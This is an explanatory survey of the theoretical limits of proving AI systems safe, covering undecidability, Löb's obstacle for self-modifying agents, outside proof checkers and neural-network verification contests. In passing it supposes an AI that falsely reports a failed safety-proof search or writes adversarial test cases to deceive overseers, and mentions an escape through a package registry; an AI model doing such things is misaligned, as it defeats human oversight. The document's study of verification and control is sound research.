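Watching a program run can prove it unsafe if it fails, but cannot prove it safe, however many runs succeed. Pérez-Acle shows that for some requirements, watching a program run can prove neither compliance nor violation. One is confidentiality, in the sense that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. If the program has published a number with one secret and nothing yet with the other, it may be leaking the secret, or it may simply be slower in the second case. Another is responsiveness, the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. A finite record cannot show that every future request will get an answer, or that an unanswered request never will.

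AI systems that find exploits or proofs usually combine a language model, which proposes candidates, with a program that checks them. Kang and Kim prove that such a system cannot get around Turing's result, even if its model was trained on every exploit and proof ever written. Their theorem covers any proposer that is a computer program, combined with any computable rule for when to give up. When the system reports success, it is always right, because the checker has accepted an actual exploit or proof. But it wrongly gives up on infinitely many unsafe programs when searching for exploits, and on infinitely many provable statements when searching for proofs.

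If the system wrongly gave up in only finitely many cases, someone could list those cases in a table and use it to correct the system's answers. The corrected system would always be right, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable. A system that never gives up can eventually find every exploit or proof that exists, but it runs forever when there is none.

A better proposer changes the order in which candidates reach the checker. This is valuable in practice, as the proofs for the 123 libraries showed, because a good order can turn a hopeless search into one that takes a few weeks. But a failed search still proves nothing, however good the prover. A dishonest AI that doesn't want people to approve a design can exploit this by reporting that it looked for a safety proof and found none, and overseers have no general way to check that report.

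### Safe programs with no proof

For any sound proof checker, some safe programs have no proof that it accepts. If every safe program had one, an overseer could sort all programs into safe and unsafe by searching for an exploit and a safety proof at the same time, because one of the searches would always succeed. Turing's result rules this out. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic, and whose proofs can be checked mechanically, leaves some true statements unproved.

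Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for one that the checker accepts as a proof that the program itself is safe. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) If it finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. So if the checker accepted such a proof, the program would find it and perform the operation, and the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. A sound checker never does that, so the search goes on forever. The program is therefore safe, but there is no proof of its safety that the checker accepts.

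The program is slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built versions for four simple checkers, 64 to 409 characters long, and each version was less than 950 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers certified the program built for it, and no program misbehaved in 100,000 steps.

The last few paragraphs prove the program safe by using an extra premise, that the checker is sound. The checker's own theory cannot prove this premise, so the argument is not a proof in that theory. A stronger theory can prove the premise, but proving the stronger theory sound requires one that is stronger still.

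Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes from Gödel's theorem that any verifier for a general AI must either miss some genuine guarantees or issue false ones. This is true, but the two faults have very different consequences. Every proof assistant in use already fails to prove some true statements. When a verifier misses a guarantee, the overseer rejects a safe program, but incompleteness never makes a sound verifier accept an unsafe one.

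#### A claimed limit on complex cases

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string *x*. The theorem is that for any sound theory and any large enough *n*, the theory cannot prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*" for any particular *x*.

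The proof is by contradiction. If the theory could prove a statement of this form, a short program could search through the theory's proofs until it found such a proof, and output the *x* in it. Apart from a fixed part, the program would contain only the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. For large *n* it would be much shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a string that, according to the theory, has no description that short.

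This argument does not depend on the policy, and Gregory Chaitin proved the same result in the 1970s for statements about complexity alone. Hasan concludes from it that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this does not follow, because a theory can prove that *x* complies without proving anything about how complex *x* is. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay at least its stopping distance behind the vehicle ahead. Noisy sensor readings can make the record of a case extremely complex, but checking compliance still takes one comparison. If a program can evaluate the policy on any single case, the record of each evaluation is a proof, so every compliant case has one. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each output, which would not work if many compliant outputs had no proof.

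The theorem does rule out some guarantees that someone might want. For example, no theory can prove, from a long enough string of key material alone, that the string has no shorter description.

### Questions about the verifier itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know", and as trusted if people assume it is safe. A system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

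The proof resembles Turing's. It uses a program that runs the AI on the program's own text to determine whether the program always stops. The program runs forever if the AI answers "yes" and stops if the AI gives any other answer. A safe AI cannot answer "yes", because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that the AI is safe can prove this in a few lines. The AI itself has to abstain, so it fails the definition of AGI.

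This result is much less alarming under the paper's definitions than under the everyday meanings of these words. In the paper, "safe" has nothing to do with harm, and a system that misses a single question does not count as AGI. People fail the same kind of test. A person asked "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" cannot truthfully answer "yes" or "no", but a bystander who sees them stay silent knows that the answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that people reason better than AI, and they note that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

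Developers cannot permanently fix the problem by improving the AI. A new version may answer correctly about the program that defeated the old one, but the same construction produces another program that defeats the new version. Allowing some error does not help either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always terminate and give probabilities, which may be off by up to 0.25. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system has to abstain on it.

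The result means that if overseers use an AI as a prover, it must sometimes abstain on programs that call it. Such programs look contrived today, but Panigrahy and Sharan suggest they may become less contrived as general-purpose systems spread.

### Proofs that exist but are too long

Real computers have finite memories, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. After that many steps, a program that receives no new input has either misbehaved or started to repeat itself. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this finiteness when they argue that a machine without a safety proof must have a flaw. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kang and Kim therefore treat the safety of real machines as if there were infinitely many cases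 to cover.

An invariant often makes it unnecessary to go through the states, as it did for the tank. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works every time. Suppose every program may run for at most *T* steps, so that running it for *T* steps settles whether it misbehaves. Now take a checker that reads a program's text and is always right, and write a program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on its own text, with the limit *T*.
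2. If the checker's answer is "safe", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the answer is "unsafe", it does nothing.

If the checker finishes well before *T* steps, the program has time to make the answer wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly *T* steps on this program, about as long as running the program would take. The program is short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in *T*. For machines with *m* bits of memory, the same argument gives a program of about *m* bits on which the checker needs on the order of 2^*m* steps.

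Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against the program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the entire run was right every time, while the other seven, including one that simulated half the run, were always wrong.

This theorem is about checkers that work without help, but a prover could give the checker a proof. Pérez-Acle notes that whether short proofs always exist is a separate question. If every safe program had a short, quickly checkable proof that it is safe, and every unsafe program had one that it is unsafe, then every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would be in NP. Whether they all are is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

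For any particular theory, though, we can easily describe a safe program whose safety proofs are all too long for any prover to write down. One example is the program that searches for a proof of its own safety, modified to stop after trying every proof shorter than 10^100 symbols. If the theory is sound, the program finds nothing and is safe. The theory can prove this, because the search is finite and a proof can record every step. But every such proof in that theory has at least 10^100 symbols, because the program would have found any shorter one and acted unsafely.

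Again, anyone who also assumes that the theory is sound can show in a few lines that the program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan have a similar result for AI systems. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that does not stop within *T* steps. This has a short proof if one assumes that the AI is safe, but the AI itself has to work for nearly *T* steps or abstain. How long a proof has to be can therefore depend heavily on what people will assume.

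Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifying a self-improving agent in even one fixed, finite environment is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Young (2025) reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Both results concern worst cases, and engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems when they check chip designs. A better prover should help most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

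To estimate how often hard cases occur, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost immediately. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, running it for 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent, and running it for 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

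The rarity of bad cases should not reassure anyone who relies on testing, because an AI that wants to deceive its overseers can write such cases on purpose. It is more reassuring for overseers who require a proof before they run a program, because they would reject any program designed to have none.

### Building systems so that they have proofs

The main reply to all these results is that engineers can choose what to build, so they do not have to judge arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose that developers start with a finite set of components that provably have the required property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This gives an infinite family of systems that all provably have the property.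 Their main example is halting. Each layer of a standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. Proving that its outputs are acceptable is much harder. Kang and Kim likewise advise designing a system together with its proof instead of trying to prove it safe after building it.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. After the AI produces an output, a separate program, the judge, tests whether it meets the specification. If it does not, the system returns a fixed output known to be acceptable. The combined system then always meets the specification, and the only thing the proof requires of the AI is that it halts.

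Filters like this avoid much of the undecidability because the overseer changes the system instead of just approving or rejecting it. The controller in the earlier example solves a puzzle and then opens the valve at high pressure. If a lock keeps the valve from opening whenever the pressure is high, the new system can be proved safe without solving the puzzle. If the original controller was already safe, the lock never blocks anything and the system behaves exactly as before. So when a device can recognise a forbidden act and block it just before it happens, it can guarantee safety with some extra computation and without excluding any safe system. Someone still has to establish that every route to the act passes through the device, which was not true of the package registry in the July 2026 escape.

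The drawback is greater when no device can recognise the violation in time. Confidentiality depends on comparing two runs of a program, only one of which happens. An action may also harm people weeks later, through a series of events that the judge would have to foresee. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that the substitute outputs may make the system less accurate.

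Designers can then restrict which programs they allow. Pérez-Acle points out that overseers need only a checkable list that includes every program they are obliged to run and no program they must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program, so it doesn't have to match the set of safe programs exactly. The Linux kernel takes this approach with eBPF programs, small extensions that users load into it, much like Necula and Lee's packet filters. Its verifier admits only programs that it can show to be safe, and it rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code works the same way, admitting a program only if its proof passes the check.

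Simple lists can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a certain kind with three, four and five states, and accepted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that the model never reaches. This rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, a similarly crude rule accepted 35.3 per cent with three states and 10.9 per cent with five. A good prover could accept many more, since it can often show that a program never reaches the forbidden operation.

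Some critics think that the restrictions would exclude every useful system. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. They think machines need this generality to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The point about the language is weak, because the seL4 team verified a program written in C, and engineers can prove that an interpreter never writes outside its assigned memory, whatever program it is given. The point about the world is stronger, because restricting the program does not define harm or explain how it comes about.

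Gumbau Mezquita also objects that a guarantee for a finite machine is too narrow, because a self-modifying AI could move to other hardware. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide in general whether a statement holds for all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita applies this result to all possible hardware configurations. But the result again limits only procedures that must handle arbitrary statements. Particular statements about systems of every size often have short proofs, like the tank's eight checks.

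The other objection is that no procedure can decide whether an AI will still be safe after its next self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general. But the theorem assumes a rule of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. An AI could instead install a new version of itself only if a sound checker has accepted a proof that the new version is safe. This rule never turns a safe system into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply, and the AI can keep changing indefinitely. (Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's results, creates a separate difficulty for an AI that has to trust its successor's proofs.) The restricted system counts as narrow only because the paper defines a general AI as one capable of unrestricted self-modification.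 The lack of a lasting guarantee for an AI that may change itself in any way is a reason not to build one.

### What more intelligence can add

A more intelligent prover faces the same limits as a simple one that tries every proof in order. If a statement has no proof in a theory, no prover will find one there, and if the shortest proof has 10^100 symbols, no prover can find a shorter one. Within those limits, a more intelligent prover could still achieve a great deal, because people have found only a tiny fraction of the proofs short enough to write down.

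Intelligence may help even more with design. The theorems are most limiting when a prover has to judge a program exactly as it stands. A prover that can also rewrite the program has much more freedom, since many programs do the same job and some are far easier to prove safe than others. If a controller's safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, a good engineer will work out what the controller is for and write a different one rather than try to prove the conjecture.

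A very capable AI might also propose new axioms. Gödel observed in 1936 that a stronger theory proves more statements and can also make the proofs of some already provable statements enormously shorter. An AI with a better sense of which axioms are true could therefore prove guarantees that are out of reach in the theories mathematicians use now. But a checker can only test whether a proof follows from the axioms, and a false axiom can allow a valid proof that an unsafe system is safe. Overseers who adopted an axiom because the AI recommended it would be trusting the AI's judgement, which the proofs were meant to make unnecessary.

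## Proofs an AI gives about itself and its successors

Requiring an accepted safety proof before an AI installs a new version of itself raises no special problem if the new version is a plain controller like the tank's. It does raise one if the new version, like the old one, decides what to do by searching for proofs, but searches better. The old version must then approve reasoning that it cannot carry out in advance, and two theorems of logic limit how it can do so.

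### What a theory can prove about itself

Let T be a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Logicians write □P for "T proves P". This is a statement about strings of symbols, so T can express it. Whenever T proves P, it also proves □P, because the steps of checking the proof of P can be turned into a proof in T that such a proof exists.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that T cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

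Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

The formula □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Anyone who relies on T believes this for every P, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only for those P that it proves anyway. Gödel's theorem is the case where P is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ means that T proves no contradiction.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, which T proves equivalent to "□S → P". Suppose T proves □P → P. The rest of the argument can be carried out in T:

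1. Assume □S. Since S is equivalent to □S → P, T also proves □S → P.
2. If T proves S, it proves □S as well. Together with step 1, this means that T proves P, so □P holds.
3. By the supposition, □P implies P, so P holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 derive P from □S. They therefore prove □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. Because T proves S, it proves □S, and from □S and □S → P it proves P.

### The Löbian obstacle

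Suppose an agent A performs an action only if the theory T proves it safe. Let Safe(b) mean "action b never leads to the bad event". A is considering whether to build a successor B, which uses the same rule and theory but finds proofs much faster.

A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B will act on proofs that A could not have found. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this problem of reasoning about a smarter successor as Vingean reflection. A can, however, read B's program and prove in T that B performs an action b only if □Safe(b). To conclude that B's actions are safe, A also needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a given b only if it already proves Safe(b). To prove the implication for every b, T would therefore have to prove every action safe, including opening the valve at high pressure.

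So A cannot approve B this way, even though B meets the standard that A applies to its own actions. Making B less clever does not help, because the same argument applies to an exact copy of A.

The earlier argument about finite runs shows that a consistent theory never proves an unsafe system safe, and this argument can be carried out in T. So for safety properties, the only premise A lacks is that T is consistent, which A cannot prove in T because of Gödel's theorem.

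The original treatment is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). They call an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. They found that the most straightforward formalism does not tile, and called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

### Weaker theories and weaker trust

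One way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor. If T₀ is the weakest theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", T₂ is T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another that uses T₀.

Few proofs about machines would need the axioms that later generations lose. The chain could also start at the trillionth theory, because a short rule generates all these axioms, and someone who believes that T₀ proves only true statements should believe the same of every theory above it. But tiling was supposed to let agents approve successors with theories as strong as their own, and these agents still never do.

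Endless chains of successors are also possible. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, discusses two constructions of infinitely many agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one formal model, naive approaches either block obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever.

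The second failure is called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a series of agents, one per day, must eventually press a button, and each can press it or leave the job to the next. The next agent acts only on a proof that someone will press the button. If today's agent trusts such proofs completely, it concludes that someone will press the button later and leaves the job. Every later agent does the same, and nobody presses the button. The paradox applies to goals that require something to happen eventually. It doesn't apply to safety properties, which require that a bad event never happen, because such an event would have to happen on a particular day and the agents have nothing to postpone.

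Weaver also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent keeps control of all actions and uses the second agent's conclusions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean allowing it to rewrite only certain parts of its source code. If the second agent hands over its proofs, the first can check each one as it arrives, without needing the general statement that whatever T proves is true. The drawback is that the first agent must be involved in every action.

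Another option is to limit the length of the proofs that a successor may use. T cannot prove that it contains no contradiction, but it can prove that no contradiction has a proof shorter than *n* symbols by going through the cases. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that there are much shorter proofs of this, whose length grows only polynomially in *n*. An agent could therefore approve a successor that acts only on T-proofs below some length. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a similar but looser approach, approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon.

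Some logicians instead change what it means for an agent to believe something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true, who do not always know whether they know something, and who hold beliefs only on strong evidence. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in this logic. But "knows" no longer means "has a proof in T", so the logic does not establish what an agent that acts on T-proofs may conclude.

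### Trust with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not need to prove that its successor is always right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it sees more proofs. Its defining property is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

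Such a reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs. Given that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, it assigns the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it finds the statement unlikely now. Sentences like "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5" are an exception. Given that the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false and the reasoner assigns it a very low probability, but given only that the future probability is extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as access to future beliefs with limited precision, and this imprecision lets the reasoner trust itself without contradiction.

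This is a kind of self-trust that T cannot have. But it holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long convergence takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run. It also covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs, whereas a successor may be a different program that takes actions.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but add that he gave no positive result. They sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. According to their main theorem, as restated in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent already knows every consequence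 of what it believes, so it would have little reason to build a better prover. The theorem applies whatever the agent's goals are, so an agent with bad goals would not strictly prefer to change them either.

The follow-up tries to replace omniscience with learning, and shows under further assumptions that the expected gain from self-modification shrinks to zero on average over time. A guarantee about the average is too weak for safety, because an agent that makes mistakes at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is wrong in an ever smaller share of its steps but never stops making mistakes.

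Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states a stricter requirement. Let δₙ be the probability that a gate accepts the *n*-th proposed change if that change is unsafe. The sum of the δₙ must be finite, and the gate must still accept enough good changes for improvement to continue indefinitely. If errors are independent, a gate with a constant error rate of 1 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping 500 unsafe changes in a row. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2 per cent forever. A gate that requires proofs and checks them soundly has an error rate of zero relative to its specification.

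Heuristic arguments may offer something between proof and learned probability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that weigh such arguments and can revise their conclusions, and finds it plausible that they could trust themselves. Its example is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that, for any finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that those axioms are consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could always infer "these axioms are consistent" from "ZFC proves these axioms consistent", but it cannot. A heuristic estimator could make that inference provisionally and withdraw it if a contradiction turned up.

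### Approval by an outside checker

Nothing in Löb's theorem stops anyone else from certifying the successor. Suppose the AI proves in T:

*If T is consistent, then B is safe.*

This is an ordinary theorem, and the argument about finite runs shows how to prove it when B acts only on T-proofs. Overseers who already assume that T is consistent can then conclude that B is safe, although strictly they must also assume that T remains consistent when "T is consistent" is added as an axiom. If every later version has to pass the same outside check, none requires a stronger assumption than the first.

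Often the AI does not need the condition. T can prove many things about a program that searches for T-proofs, for instance that it never writes outside its assigned memory. With the lock on the tank's valve, A can likewise prove B safe without assuming anything about B's reasoning. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the claim that B is safe depends on B's proofs being correct.

So the obstacle matters much less when people keep a fixed checker, as in the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues, than when an AI has to justify its whole future by itself. It returns if the AI may replace the checker or the theory. If the AI wants to install a checker for a stronger theory, it cannot prove in the old theory that the new one is consistent, because the new theory's consistency implies the old one's. People would have to decide whether to accept the new checker.

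Gumbau Mezquita argues that outside supervision fails too, because anything that can adequately supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to having one AI judge another by its behaviour. It does not apply to a proof checker, because a checker does not need to understand or predict the AI. A checker is also a short, fixed program, whereas the theorem about the regress assumes supervisors that modify themselves.

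Gumbau Mezquita's point about timing also applies to proof checkers. Checking takes time, and the new version acts uncertified if it starts before the check finishes. The overseers can prevent this by making the system wait, which slows it down somewhat.

### Results on repeated self-modification

Self-improvement also raises difficulties unrelated to Löb's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a gate must accept or reject each proposed update in finite time, it cannot accept all the improvements and reject everything else. As in Turing's proof, the counterexample is a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails if accepted and succeeds if rejected.

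A gate that flips coins and errs with probability at most one third is also impossible. A deterministic program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, which would make it the perfect gate that cannot exist. Moser and colleagues formalized their main theorems in Lean.

A gate that requires proofs rejects that program and loses one improvement. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be both reliable and complete if it runs a finite number of proposals, each for a limited time, but only relative to the score measured within that time. They construct a chain of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

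Checking the first update carefully does not help with later ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two self-modifying agents with the same language model, the same initial tests and the same first successor. One can still improve after that, while the other never does, and no measurement at the first step can tell them apart. The result is about improvement, but an unrestricted later update could just as easily introduce a danger.

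A proof can cover later updates if its invariant includes the gate that checks them. Each version must act safely and submit any further change to the same gate. If the first version meets both requirements and the gate accepts only versions that meet them, every later version will meet them too.

Current self-improving systems select changes on evidence of performance and prove nothing about their successors, so Löb's theorem does not constrain them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, approximates that idea with coding agents that edit their own code. The paper reports that earlier agents of this kind favoured changes that raised their benchmark scores, and that a high score was a poor predictor of how well an agent would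 go on improving.

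## What can be proved about a trained neural network

An outside checker can certify a new AI system only if someone can state and prove a theorem about it. Today the system would be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody chooses them to make proofs easier. Proofs about the network may be far too long, and people understand little of what the weights do. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because a network with finitely many layers always halts.

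### A theorem about a list of numbers

After training, a network is a fixed function *f* from inputs to outputs. Theorems about it usually have the form "for every input *x* in some set, the output *f*(*x*) has a certain property." Most research concerns local robustness. For example, if the network correctly classifies a photograph as a stop sign, the theorem would be that it still does so when each pixel value changes by at most ε.

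Two neurons are enough to show how such a proof works. Suppose the inputs are two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and each neuron applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network labels the input "stop sign" if the score is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, so the score is 1.

Now let each input change by up to 0.2. The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Here x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so it is always positive. This proves the theorem for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

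If the inputs can change by up to 0.3, the same method gives a score between −0.2 and 2.2, which does not prove robustness. The network is still robust, because neither neuron's input is ever negative in this range, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.4. Interval propagation gives a looser bound because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₂ = −0.3, with the lowest h₂, which needs x₂ = 0.3.

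Such losses grow quickly with depth. A better method, CROWN, writes each bound as a linear formula in the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced CROWN with plain intervals for some of the intermediate steps. This changed the final bounds by a few units in four-layer networks and by 750 or more in a six-layer network.

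When CROWN's bounds are also too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron's input is positive or negative. With *n* neurons there may be 2^*n* cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, deciding whether some allowed input violates a property is NP-complete. They showed how to turn a logical formula into a network that has a violating input exactly when the formula can be true. Unless P equals NP, every method that always gives the right answer therefore takes impractically long on some networks.

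An input that violates a robustness property is short evidence that the network is not robust, since anyone can run the network on it. Most complexity theorists expect that some robust networks have no comparably short proof of robustness, in which case even a stronger prover could not find one.

### How large the verified networks are

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how the winning tool, called α,β-CROWN, did on networks of very different sizes:

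| Networks | Weights in each | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

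Tools for verifying the collision-avoidance networks have become much faster. When researchers first tested these properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186, taking less than two minutes on each.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The properties tested on VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, cover changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes across the whole image. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights, but the tool left 75 of their 200 properties undecided. The designers had limited these transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, though they had also removed the easiest properties from the test. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had a single hidden layer and was used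 only to measure memory use. In another of their tests, the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes and the data needed to handle the many cases about 1.5 gigabytes.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One deals with questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other with medical queries. A larger language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the small classifier labels it. Each theorem states that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The theorem doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a paraphrase outside the box. Even with this limited scope, most of the properties were false.

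The verdicts also depend on the verifiers being correct. The contest included 50 false properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18. Most of these tools don't produce a proof that a small independent checker could examine. Kaulen and colleagues want future contests to require such proofs.

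### Two objections from a software tester

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers overstate what it can do. One objection is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

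The contest results support this for large language models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable theorem about a model of the size people use. Defenders can reply that many safety-critical networks are small, and that a verified filter can check a large network's outputs without a proof about the network itself. Understanding the network better might also shorten the proofs. But extra computing power alone will not make the current methods work on large networks, because the number of cases can double with every added neuron.

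Hatfield-Dodds also objects that most proofs treat weights as real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of operations can therefore change a network's output, and different processors may use different orders.

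This problem also occurs in practice. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed inputs that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust. The inputs exploited rounding errors that the verifier did not account for.

A verifier can include rounding in the proof, as PyRAT, another tool in the contest, is designed to do. If exact arithmetic gives a score of at least 0.2, and no order of operations can introduce an error above 0.001, the score is positive on every machine covered by that limit. Many theorems have enough margin to hold despite rounding, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in calling conclusions about real numbers "completely irrelevant". But someone has to prove the limit on rounding errors, and an attacker will look for the inputs where the margin is smallest. For large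 networks, a worst-case limit on rounding may be too loose to help.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Local robustness concerns only the inputs near a given one. One could prove a guarantee about all inputs by running the network on each, but any useful network has too many possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to find shorter proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to work out how the network does its task.

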